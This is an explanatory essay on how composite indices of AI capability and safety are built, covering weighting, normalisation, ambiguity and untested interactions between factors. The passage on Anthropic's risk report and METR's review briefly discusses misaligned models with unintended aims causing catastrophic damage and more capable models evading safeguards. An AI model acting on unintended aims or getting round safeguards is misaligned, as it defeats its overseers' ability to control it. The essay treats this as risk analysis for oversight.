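# What composite indices of AI capability and safety assume about uncertainty

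## What composite indices are and where AI uses them

A composite index is a single number or grade that combines several measurements. For example, the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, combines a country's health, education and income into one figure. In artificial intelligence, some composite indices now rank models by capability, and others grade the companies behind the models on safety or openness.

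Each of the separate measurements is an indicator. In AI an indicator is usually either a score on a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, or a judgement about something a company does, such as whether it lets outsiders test its models. The full set of indicator values for one model or company is its profile. The formula or procedure that turns a profile into a score is the aggregation rule. In general form:

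score = f(x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the indicator values and f is the aggregation rule. The commonest choice of f, according to da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, is the plain or weighted average:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

Each weight w sets how much an indicator counts in the total, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a model scores 80 in coding, 60 in science and 40 in general knowledge. If coding counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the model gets 65. With equal weights, it gets 60.

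The function f has to return a value for every possible profile, including ones nobody has seen. Under the first set of weights, a model with 100 in coding and 0 in the other two subjects would get 50, the same as a model with 50 in all three. The formula equates the two even if no model has the first profile and nobody knows what such a model would be good for.

### How builders construct an index

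The OECD and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, wrote the standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). No second edition seems to exist, and the Commission's *Toolkit* page, last updated in December 2025, still offers the 2008 text alongside software and shorter guides. One of these, the Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, follows much the same sequence of steps and adds rules of thumb, such as that a builder should have data for at least 65% of the cases on every indicator.

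The OECD takes no side on whether people should build such indices. It quotes the economist Andrew Sharpe, who describes two camps. "Aggregators" think a single summary number can capture something real and is very good at winning attention, while "non-aggregators" would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators because they find the weighting arbitrary. The United Nations' expert group on alternatives to GDP took the second approach in 2026, when it published a dashboard of separate indicators and proposed no composite, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues report.

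Apart from statistical checks, the OECD's ten steps for building a composite index consist of six decisions. A reader who sees only the final number cannot tell how the builder made any of them.

The builder first decides what the index should measure. Gross domestic product has an agreed theory, in which prices are the weights, and statisticians have spent some fifty years refining the accounts. The OECD warns that newer concepts such as competitiveness lack this kind of support, and "intelligence" or "safety" in an AI system surely lacks it too. An AI index therefore depends heavily on its builder's own definition. For example, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis covers mainly English text, and the company reports multilingual ability separately. Someone who needs a Swahili assistant could not judge from the headline score whether a model would be suitable.

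Builders next choose indicators. The OECD would like them to start from what is desirable to measure, not from what is available, though it accepts that they will compromise. Availability matters a lot in AI. The research group Epoch AI leaves out of its capability index all benchmarks that report Elo ratings, which are chess-style ratings from head-to-head comparisons, because its statistical model requires scores between 0 and 1. Gaps in the data force further choices. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 548 model configurations from a public leaderboard (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting) and found that only 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks in the study. A builder in that position must drop models, drop benchmarks, or fill the gaps with assumed values, which is called imputation.

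An index score can also change because its indicators changed, even if what it measures did not. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts what AI companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that this edition also scored companies that earlier ones had not. Some of the fall may reflect a real drop in disclosure, but the two averages alone are not enough to tell how much.

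Builders then have to put the indicators on one scale, a step called normalisation. One common method, min-max, subtracts the lowest value in the data and divides by the range, so that the worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 1. Another subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The OECD points out that a single extreme value can distort the min-max scale, and that extreme values have a larger effect on the composite under the second method. Builders can also fix the end points by hand, a choice that is easy to miss. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis converts the Elo rating from one of its benchmarks by the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, cut off at 0 and 1. A lead of 200 Elo points therefore becomes 0.1, and since the benchmark has a weight of 15%, the lead adds 1.5 points to the final index of 100. If the company divided by 1000 instead,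 the same lead would add 3 points, even though the stated weight would still be 15%.

Most of the argument about composite indices is over their weights. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them, including the equal weights that most indices use. Weighting indicators equally can also weight the subjects behind them very unequally. If an index gives three coding tests and one science test the same weight, coding makes up three-quarters of the index. Statistics cannot settle whether the three coding tests measure the same thing. In an index of e-business readiness that the OECD discusses, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Depending on what the index is for, one could treat this as double counting and reduce the weights, or treat the two figures as different aspects of adoption and keep the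 weights unchanged.

The rule for combining the indicators determines whether a high value on one can make up for a low value on another, a property called compensation. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues give an example with two indicators scored from 0 to 1. Country X scores 0.5 on both, and country Y scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. An ordinary average gives both countries 0.5. A geometric mean, which for two indicators is the square root of their product, gives X 0.5 and Y 0.

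Finally, the builder publishes the index and must decide how much of the earlier steps to show. The OECD recommends publishing scores and ranks with uncertainty bounds, and noted in 2008 that very few studies even mentioned the uncertainty involved in building an index. AI benchmarks often leave out uncertainty too. Zhu cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, of which only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

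### Five types of index in AI

The simplest type of composite index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for example, combines nine evaluations in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

A second type uses a statistical model to infer a system's latent ability, which can't be observed directly, from its results on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index works this way and uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its model jointly estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each benchmark, so that systems tested on different benchmarks can be compared.

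Other indices use grades from a panel. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts gave nine companies letter grades in six domains, based on evidence organised under 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, averaged the grades.

Counting disclosures takes less judgement at the end and more at the start, when the index's builder writes the questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public.

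The remaining type is an overall probability of harm built from several estimates. An analyst splits a bad outcome into conditions that must all hold, estimates the probability of each one given the ones before it, and multiplies the results. Estimates of 50%, 40% and 10% give 2%. People seldom call such a figure an index, but like an index, it combines several uncertain inputs into one number by a rule.

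### Estimating a thing or defining it

Psychologists call measurement reflective when the indicators reflect a common cause. For example, a room's temperature causes the readings of several thermometers hung in it, so the average of the readings estimates a temperature that existed before anyone measured it. Without one of the thermometers, the average would still estimate that temperature, only a little less precisely.

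Socioeconomic status works the other way round. Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, take four indicators of it: education, occupational prestige, income and neighbourhood. A person who finishes a degree gains in status at once, even if job, pay and address stay the same. The indicators make up the status, and if the builder drops income, the index now measures something else. This is formative measurement. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues write the two as equations, with η for the quantity of interest:

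reflective: xⱼ = λⱼη + εⱼ

formative: η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + ... + γₙxₙ + ζ

In the first, each indicator depends on η, with a strength λ and an error ε. In the second, η depends on the indicators and on ζ, which stands for whatever else goes into it. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) adds that if the builder of a published score leaves out ζ, so that the formula fixes the result completely, the coefficients no longer describe effects. They are only weights, and the composite is a matter of convenience.

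The difference determines which choices evidence can show to be mistaken. Two index builders who disagree about how to infer a latent ability can, for example, check whose estimate better predicts results on a test that neither has used. If they disagree about whether whistleblower protection should count twice as much as watermarking in a safety grade, no measurement will settle the dispute, because it is about what they mean by safety.

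A good statistical fit does not show which kind of index one has. Stenner, Burdick and Stone describe a 1979 study in which researchers fitted a latent-trait model to nine yes-or-no facts about 490 people on parole, such as whether they had a high school diploma or planned to live with a spouse. The data seemed to fit overall, although some items showed serious signs of instability, and the researchers spoke of measuring an ability to complete parole. But a diploma more plausibly helps a person complete parole than results from an ability to do so. The model reflects only how the answers correlate, which does not establish what causes what.

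Epoch AI's index is clearly meant to be reflective, since the company compares it to an IQ test and says it should capture "a broad, underlying capability". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do and says it makes that assumption mainly for simplicity. The transparency count is formative, since transparency consists of disclosing things, and the safety grades are best read the same way. Artificial Analysis's index is harder to classify. Its formula has fixed weights and no error term, which makes it a definition, but the company presents the result as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence", which sounds like an estimate. A probability of harm fits neither description well. Its inputs are multiplied according to probability theory, so the analyst has no weights to choose,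 but the inputs can still be badly wrong.

### Who uses the scores

Buyers use capability scores to choose between models. Zhu writes that leaderboard rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise, but offers this as motivation for the study and does not measure the rankings' influence. A buyer usually needs a model for one job, and a general index may be a poor guide to how well a model does that job. Artificial Analysis warns that its index may not apply to every use, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field.

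Journalists mostly want the ranking. The Future of Life Institute lists The New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that featured the Winter 2025 edition of its index. One of the institute's own headline findings for summer 2026 is that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

Forecasters need more than a ranking of models, because they draw trend lines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents the index as a way to follow capabilities over longer periods, which single benchmarks cannot do once the best models score near 100%. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a person. This comparison makes sense only if five points represent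 the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top, an assumption that a journalist's league table doesn't need because it only ranks models.

The OECD says policymakers use composite indices to set priorities and compare performance, but worries that the "big picture" invites them to draw simplistic conclusions. In AI, policymakers' decisions include which developers to examine more closely and which practices to require of them. Companies read the indices too, and the Future of Life Institute gives each one a list of changes that would raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a full safety framework and setting up a whistleblower policy.

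## Known odds, unknown odds and untested combinations of factors

A company that follows the Future of Life Institute's advice can expect a better grade. Whether its models become any less dangerous depends on how the new practices interact with everything else the company does, which usually nobody has measured. An index builder still has to score the company, and how far readers can trust that score depends on what kind of uncertainty the builder faced.

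### Risk and ambiguity

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. As the online essay *Risk and uncertainty* presents it, risk means that people know the odds but not the outcome. They can work out some odds in advance, such as the chance that a fair die will show a six, and estimate others from records, such as how often cancer screening gives a wrong diagnosis. Under ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, people do not know the odds either, because the situation has so many unique features that there are no similar cases to count. The essay's examples are a new type of virus and a military intervention. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, lists "unknown unknowns" and "radical uncertainty" among the other names for roughly the same idea.

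AI involves both known and unknown odds. If a model has answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, its chance of getting the next one of the same sort right is about 80%. This is a risk, because the odds are known. The odds that the same model would do something disastrous if a company gave it passwords and left it alone for a month are much closer to unknown, like those of a new virus.

### Ellsberg's urn

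The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg devised the standard example of ambiguity. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and in the version on EconPort, a university teaching site, a correct bet on its colour pays $100.

The chance of red is 1/3. The chance of "black or yellow" is known to be 2/3, whatever the mix of the two. But the chance of black alone could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and so could the chance of yellow.

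A player now makes two choices. The first is between a bet on red and a bet on black. The second is between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Many people take red in the first and "black or yellow" in the second. Each choice looks sensible, since each time they take the bet whose odds they know. But no single set of probabilities fits both:

first choice: P(red) > P(black)

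second choice: P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red)

Yellow appears on both sides of the second line and cancels out, which leaves the opposite of the first line. This contradiction arises whatever the player believes about the urn, even if she suspects that somebody rigged it. Her attitude to money cannot explain it either, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

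This matters because the standard theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage had put into axioms, requires people to act as if they had one set of probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people neither follow the axioms in such situations nor wish to, but that their behaviour is still "deliberate and orderly". He described them as acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates, though they do not expect the worst.

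An easy way to avoid the contradiction is to split the unknown part evenly. Black and yellow then each get a probability of 1/3, and a player who believes this has no reason to prefer either bet in either choice. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there are no grounds for telling them apart. The principle turns ambiguity into risk without any new information about what is in the urn.

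But the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a new AI system could list "safe" and "harmful" and put the chance of harm at 1/2. With the list "safe", "slightly harmful" and "very harmful", the same person would put it at 2/3. The philosopher Dominic Roser, whom *Risk and uncertainty* quotes at length, notes that there is often no natural way to divide up the outcomes. Scientists still use the principle. In Roser's example, Wigley and Raper assumed in a 2001 article in *Science* that several scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions were equally likely, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had declined to give probabilities for them.

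### Nine companies and 137 billion profiles

The Future of Life Institute's index has 37 indicators and covers nine companies. Its experts weigh rich evidence freely, but suppose for simplicity that each indicator were a yes-or-no question and that the score were a weighted sum. A profile would then be a string of 37 answers. The number of possible strings is 2 multiplied by itself 37 times:

2³⁷ = 137,438,953,472

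Nine companies can show at most nine of these combinations, or about one in 15 billion. The weighted sum still gives every combination a score, using only 37 weights.

The formula needs little information to score every profile because each "yes" adds the same amount in all of them. About 69 billion pairs of profiles differ only in whether the company has a whistleblower policy, and in every pair the two scores differ by the same amount. In real companies the policy's value surely varies. It may be worth a lot if the board can act on what a whistleblower reports, but almost nothing if managers can bury the report. Two factors interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Anyone who builds an index by adding up indicators assumes that no pair or larger group of them interacts.

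Data from nine companies could not test this. Even if a researcher knew how much harm each company would eventually cause, she would have only nine results from which to estimate 37 weights. Infinitely many sets of weights would normally fit all nine results perfectly, so she could not identify the right weights, let alone check whether a sum was the right formula.

People know the odds of a combination in the urn but not the odds of its parts. With an index, they often have the opposite problem, knowing something about the parts but nothing about most combinations. In both cases they fill the gap with a simple rule, splitting the odds evenly for the urn and adding the parts for the index.

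When people treat a safety grade as a definition, it is formative, so the builder defines what each profile is worth and there is no hidden fact to get wrong. But a regulator who uses the grade to decide which company to inspect first is treating it as a guide to harm, and it can be wrong about harm.

### Giving every combination its own value

The builder of a composite index can give a weight to each set of indicators instead of to each indicator. Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019) did a version of this in *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* for the European Innovation Scoreboard, which compares countries on 27 indicators. The list of weights for all the sets is called a capacity, written μ. The empty set must have weight 0 and the full set weight 1, and adding an indicator to a set must never lower the set's weight.

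n indicators can form 2ⁿ sets. The conditions fix the values of only two of these sets, so the builder has to choose the other 2ⁿ − 2. That means 6 values for three indicators, 510 for nine (the number in Artificial Analysis's index), and about 134 million for twenty-seven.

A capacity can represent interactions between indicators. Two indicators interact positively if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and negatively if it is worth less. A capacity also describes the choices of Ellsberg's players well. Suppose a player values a bet on red at 1/3, black at 1/4, yellow at 1/4, "black or yellow" at 2/3 and "red or yellow" at 7/12. She will then choose red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as many people do. These values form a valid capacity, but they can't be probabilities because the value of "black or yellow" is more than the values of black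 and yellow added together.

To turn a capacity and a profile into a score, the builder uses a formula called the Choquet integral, which works through the profile in layers from the bottom up. Take again the model that scores 80 in coding, 60 in science and 40 in general knowledge. It reaches 40 in all three subjects, so the first 40 points count at the value of the full set. It gets the next 20 points only in coding and science, and these count at the value of that pair. The last 20 are in coding alone:

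score = 40 × μ(all three) + 20 × μ(coding, science) + 20 × μ(coding)

If coding is worth 0.5 and coding and science together are worth 0.75, the score is 40 + 15 + 10 = 65, the same as the weighted average in the earlier example. A builder might give the pair 0.9 if they think coding and science reinforce each other, for a score of 68, or 0.6 if they think the two mostly overlap, for a score of 62. The conditions on a capacity allow any value from 0.5 to 1 for the pair here, so the score can range from 60 to 70 without any change to the individual values of coding, science or knowledge.

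The formula used only two of the six free numbers. With n indicators, one profile uses at most n − 1 of them. Nine models tested on nine indicators would therefore use at most 72 of the 510 free numbers. The remaining numbers, at least 438 of them, would not affect any model in the table unless a model with a new pattern of strengths were added.

Because 510 numbers are too many to set by hand, Corrente and colleagues allow interactions only between pairs of indicators, which they call a 2-additive capacity. Each indicator still has its own weight, and each pair adds a term equal to a number multiplied by the lower of the two scores. Raising only the higher score therefore leaves the pair's term unchanged. With this restriction, nine indicators need 44 free numbers, and 37 need 702.

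They also think it pointless to ask experts for the numbers directly, because there are too many and their meaning is hard to grasp. Their method instead asks for comparisons, such as which of two countries is doing better or which of two indicators matters more, and works back to capacities that agree with the answers. This is a sensible way to find out what experts prefer, but it can't identify an effect they have never seen. Ruling out interactions among three or more indicators also makes the same kind of assumption as an additive index, which rules out interactions altogether.

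### Three harmless factors

Suppose a safety team is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, for three factors that might make it dangerous: the skill to break into computers, open access to the internet, and the ability to act without a person approving each step. The team switches on one factor at a time and scores the harm from 0 to 100. Every test gives 0, because a skilled agent with no connection has nothing to break into, an unskilled one on the open internet only reads web pages, and one that needs no approval but lacks both skill and a connection can at most spoil its own files.

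| Factors present | Measured harm | Additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Skill | 0 | 0 |
| Internet | 0 | 0 |
| No approval | 0 | 0 |
| Skill, internet | not tested | 0 |
| Skill, no approval | not tested | 0 |
| Internet, no approval | not tested | 0 |
| All three | not tested | 0 |

The additive estimate fits all four measurements exactly, so a check of how well it fits the data would find nothing wrong. The full equation for the last row has more in it. With s, n and u for the separate effects of skill, the internet and unapproved action, and I for each interaction, it is:

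harm = s + n + u + I(s,n) + I(s,u) + I(n,u) + I(s,n,u)

The tests show that the first three terms are 0 but give no information about the other four. Even if the team tested every pair and found no harm, the last term could still be anything from 0 to 100. A fire, for example, needs fuel, oxygen and a spark, and any two of them are harmless without the third.

An ordinary capacity would not help the team, because it sets the value of the full set to 1 by definition, and the team is uncertain about that value. They would have to measure it instead.

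Analysts with the same four measurements will report very different answers depending on which default they use. One who adds up the effects will report 0, one who applies the principle of indifference to the whole scale will report 50, and one who prepares for the worst will report 100.

With three factors, eight tests cover every row of the table. With 37, there are 666 pairs, 7,770 groups of three and 137 billion combinations in all. A well-funded team could automate tests of the pairs and perhaps the groups of three, but no team could test every combination.

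### The argument and the objections to it

The case against reading a single score as though it were known has four premises.

1. Nobody has observed most of the profiles that an index can score.
2. The joint effect of the factors in an unobserved profile is ambiguous, which is to say that people don't know its odds.
3. An additive score gives such a profile a definite value by setting all interactions to zero, and there is no evidence for the zero.
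4. Some interactions are large enough to change a decision.

If all this is right, someone who relies on the score of an untested profile may make a bad decision, and they won't be able to see that risk from the score.

Most of the 137 billion possible profiles will never exist, because a company with no safety framework can't have an outsider review it, and companies that do one careful thing tend to do others. It is hard to say how many profiles are realistic, but the number is far smaller. Even if the 37 practices came in nine bundles, each of which a company adopted whole or not at all, there would still be 512 profiles and only nine companies. Untested profiles are less of a problem when a new company closely resembles one that people have already studied, but they remain a problem when a company does something unusual.

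Many Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, deny that there is any ambiguity in the sense the argument needs. *Risk and uncertainty* argues that known and unknown odds differ only by degree. Nobody can be certain of a probability, even for a die roll, since somebody might have swapped the die. Nobody is totally ignorant of a probability either, because even a new virus has something in common with earlier ones, and anyone would think it more likely to kill under a million people than over a trillion, which is more than the population of the Earth. The essay also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that people can reliably beat chance when they forecast events of this sort a few years ahead. Roser compares someone who discards a shaky probability to a pilot who shuts her eyes because her eyesight is poor.

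This seems right as advice to people who have to act. A regulator who must approve or block a model by a deadline will rely on some probability, whether or not she writes it down. But it does little to defend a single score. A Bayesian who doesn't know how large an interaction is would assign probabilities to many possible sizes, including zero. For the agent with all three factors, she might give a 60% chance of almost no harm and a 15% chance of severe harm, information that an analyst leaves out by reporting 0.

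A single probability can also hide how little someone knows. Without its red balls, Ellsberg's urn holds 60 balls, each black or yellow. One person has counted them and found 30 of each. Another knows nothing about the mix and treats every number of black balls from 0 to 60 as equally likely. Both say that the chance of drawing black is 50%. If they then watch ten draws, with the ball put back each time, and all ten are black, the first person still says 50% but the second now says about 92%. A Bayesian can easily represent this difference, but only by keeping the whole distribution of belief over the possible mixes. A reader who saw only the two 50% figures could not tell that one of them would change after the draws.

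A more practical challenge to the premise about addition comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1979 that crude linear scores often predict better than experts, even when nobody has worked out the best weights. One reason is that experts, unlike formulas, judge the same case differently on different days. The exact weights also often matter little, because indicators tend to rise and fall together. If three indicators on a common scale each have a correlation of 0.5 with the others, a score with weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter has a correlation of about 0.98 with one that weights them equally.

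Using simple rules also avoids mistaking noise for a pattern. Gutfraind mentions a parallel from finance, where investors who split their money evenly between assets did better than those who estimated each asset's performance from limited data. Anyone who tried to estimate 510 values from nine companies would have the same problem as the second group, but much worse.

Dawes's argument is strong when there are many past cases, each indicator clearly points one way and the new case resembles the old ones. An employer sorting a thousand ordinary applications should probably add up the points. But Dawes compared formulas with experts, and neither has any evidence to work from when a combination of factors is untested. His comparison therefore supports neither an index builder who claims the formula is right in such a case nor a critic who would rather trust an expert's hunch.

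Accuracy across ordinary cases can also hide failure in rare ones. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and only two have the skill, the connection and the freedom to act without approval. An additive score predicts no harm from any agent. If those two cause serious damage, its predictions will still be right for 998 of the 1,000 agents, which is excellent by the usual standards of prediction but useless for preventing the damage.

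The remaining objection is that interactions are mostly small. People who design experiments often assume that single factors matter most, pairs matter less, and larger groups hardly matter at all. This assumption has a good mathematical basis when changes are small and effects are smooth. If a company halves the size of two improvements, the separate effect of each falls by about half, but their interaction falls by about three-quarters because it depends on the product of the two changes. Adding the separate effects is therefore usually a decent approximation close to a well-studied case.

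Yes-or-no indicators, however, don't allow small changes. A model either has internet access or it doesn't, and gaining access may be what makes an existing skill dangerous. The builder also needs to know which interactions are small. A set of 37 indicators has 666 pairs, so even if 99% of the interactions are negligible, about seven are not, and an additive score doesn't identify them. Attackers also deliberately search for dangerous combinations, so a combination that is rare among ordinary users may be common among the people who matter most for safety.

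Together, these objections make a good case for simple addition when buyers are choosing between familiar models for ordinary work. The case is weaker for anyone judging a model that differs from all earlier ones, as nearly every major AI release does.

### A low rating and a more capable model

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of how likely its models were to contribute to a catastrophe. (Here "risk" has its everyday meaning of possible harm.) One part deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with aims its developers never intended does great damage in a position of trust. Anthropic rates this risk "low", based on eight claims about what the models can do, what they are inclined to do, and whether safeguards would limit the damage. The rating is a composite of these claims,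 even though it is a word rather than a number. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, the rating in the company's previous report was "very low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on the safeguards or on the training meant to give the models good aims. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

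The reason for a low risk rating matters more than the rating itself when considering the next model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model sets out to cause a disaster and has a 1% chance of being able to. If the safeguards fail 10% of the time, the chance of disaster is 0.1%. If they fail 90% of the time, it is 0.9%. Both are low, so readers can infer almost nothing from a low rating about how good the safeguards are. If the model's chance of being able to cause the disaster rises to 90%, the same two failure rates give a 9% and an 81% chance of disaster. Even these figures assume that safeguards fail no more often against a strong model than against a weak one, which is doubtful, since a more capable model may also be better at evading them.

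Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". There are signs that limits on capability are becoming harder to rely on in a neighbouring area, the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the company's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning models now score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart.

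A company can deal with part of the problem by stating which models a rating covers. In 2025, Anthropic rated two existing models and argued that the assessment also applied to future ones within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). If Jurkovic and colleagues are right about why the 2026 rating was low, that rating's scope should stop at models about as capable as those assessed. A much more capable model would need a new assessment even if Anthropic left every safeguard unchanged.

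## Weights, and whether a strength may cancel a weakness

METR's reviewers could agree that Anthropic's risk was low without relying much on its safeguards, because the models' limited capabilities made up for doubts about those safeguards. People who grade by judgement decide case by case whether a strength offsets a weakness, while the builder of a weighted average sets a fixed rate for all such tradeoffs in advance.

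### Weights as exchange rates

Weights in an average work as exchange rates between indicators, even though they look like statements of importance. If coding has a weight of 15% and automation 5%, a model can lose three points in automation for every point it gains in coding and keep the same total. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) interpret the ratio of two weights as the amount by which one indicator must rise to offset a one-point fall in the other.

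Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine evaluations, one of which counts as two components, so there are ten weights. One evaluation, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long office projects, and the company scores it by Elo rating. A gain of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase adds 0.75 points to the index. The table shows how much a model would have to gain on each of the other components to add the same amount.

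| Component | Weight | Gain worth 0.75 index points | In whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 100 Elo points | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 5 percentage points | about 7 of 132 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | 5 percentage points | 3 or 4 of 70 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 7.5 percentage points | 5 of 66 |
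| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 7.5 percentage points | 3 of 40 |
| HLE-Diamond (difficult exam questions) | 10% | 7.5 percentage points | 75 of 1,000 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy (facts) | 10% | 7.5 percentage points | 225 of 3,000 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 15 percentage points | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 15 percentage points | about 99 of 657 |
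| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 15 percentage points | 15 of 100 |

Three physics problems therefore count as much as 225 factual questions or 99 office workflows. That might seem fair to a physicist, but surely not to a company that wants to automate its invoices.

The rates are also the same at every level of ability. A model that goes from 5% to 10% on FrontierCode gains 0.75 points, and so does one that goes from 90% to 95%. The only exception is AA-Briefcase, where the company cuts off the scale at both ends, so changes in Elo above 2,500 or below 500 make no difference.

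Some of these trades are smaller than the noise in the tests. Suppose a model can reliably solve half of all possible tasks like those in Terminal-Bench-Science. On a random set of 70, its result would typically be off by about 6 percentage points, which is 0.9 points on the index. Artificial Analysis describes confidence intervals for the Elo ratings in GDPval-AA, a test no longer in the index. These intervals measure how precisely the company can estimate a rating from a limited number of comparisons between models. They do not cover doubts about the weights, so even a very narrow interval would not justify the rate of 3 physics problems to 225 facts.

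### Strict tests in a lenient total

In several of the components, a strength cannot cancel a weakness within a task. In AutomationBench-AA, an agent works in simulated copies of business software such as Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives to achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent that breaks one guardrail gets 0 for the task, however many objectives it completes. FrontierCode 2.0 similarly gives a code change 0 if it fails any check that the graders class as blocking.

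GDP.pdf counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, and its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them in only about half its answers.

But the index then averages these strict results. A model that broke a guardrail in every task of AutomationBench-AA would lose at most 5 index points, and could recover them by gaining 33 percentage points on FrontierCode. Averaging is reasonable for a buyer comparing models for many kinds of work. Deleting the wrong customer's record makes a workflow worthless, but a model that is bad at workflows may still be very good at physics. For someone deciding whether to trust an agent with the company's passwords, the broken guardrails matter much more than their weight in the index implies.

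### Stated weights and actual influence

Even a builder who is happy with the exchange rates may be surprised by which indicators decide the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one-third each. Suppose the three are uncorrelated, but publications vary far more from person to person, with a variance of 7 against 1 for each of the others. Differences in publications then account for 78% of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for these two, but with uncorrelated indicators the shares have to add up to 100%.)

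The dean could rescale all three scores to the same variance, but correlations between them could still give them unequal influence on the total. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and only 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that the equal weights favour teaching over publications by almost three to one.

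To measure this kind of influence, Paruolo and colleagues use what they call the main effect of an indicator:

main effect of xᵢ = variance of E(score | xᵢ) / variance of score

Here E(score | xᵢ) is the average score of all cases with a given value of the indicator. The main effect is the share of the variance in scores that would disappear, on average, if one held that indicator fixed. When the relationship is linear, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the score. Main effects can sum to more than 1 because correlated indicators contain some of the same information.

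The paper reports these results for the 2009 Human Development Index and for the 2008 university ranking from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*:

| Index | Indicator | Stated weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| | GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 |
| University ranking | Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 |
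| | Citations per staff member | 20% | 0.38 |
| | Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 0.21 |
| | Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 |
| | International students | 5% | 0.16 |
| | International staff | 5% | 0.12 |

In the Human Development Index, enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same main effect. The four indicators are so closely correlated that ranking countries by any one of them gives roughly the same order, and the paper calls the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the university ranking, employer opinion has half the weight of citations but a larger main effect.

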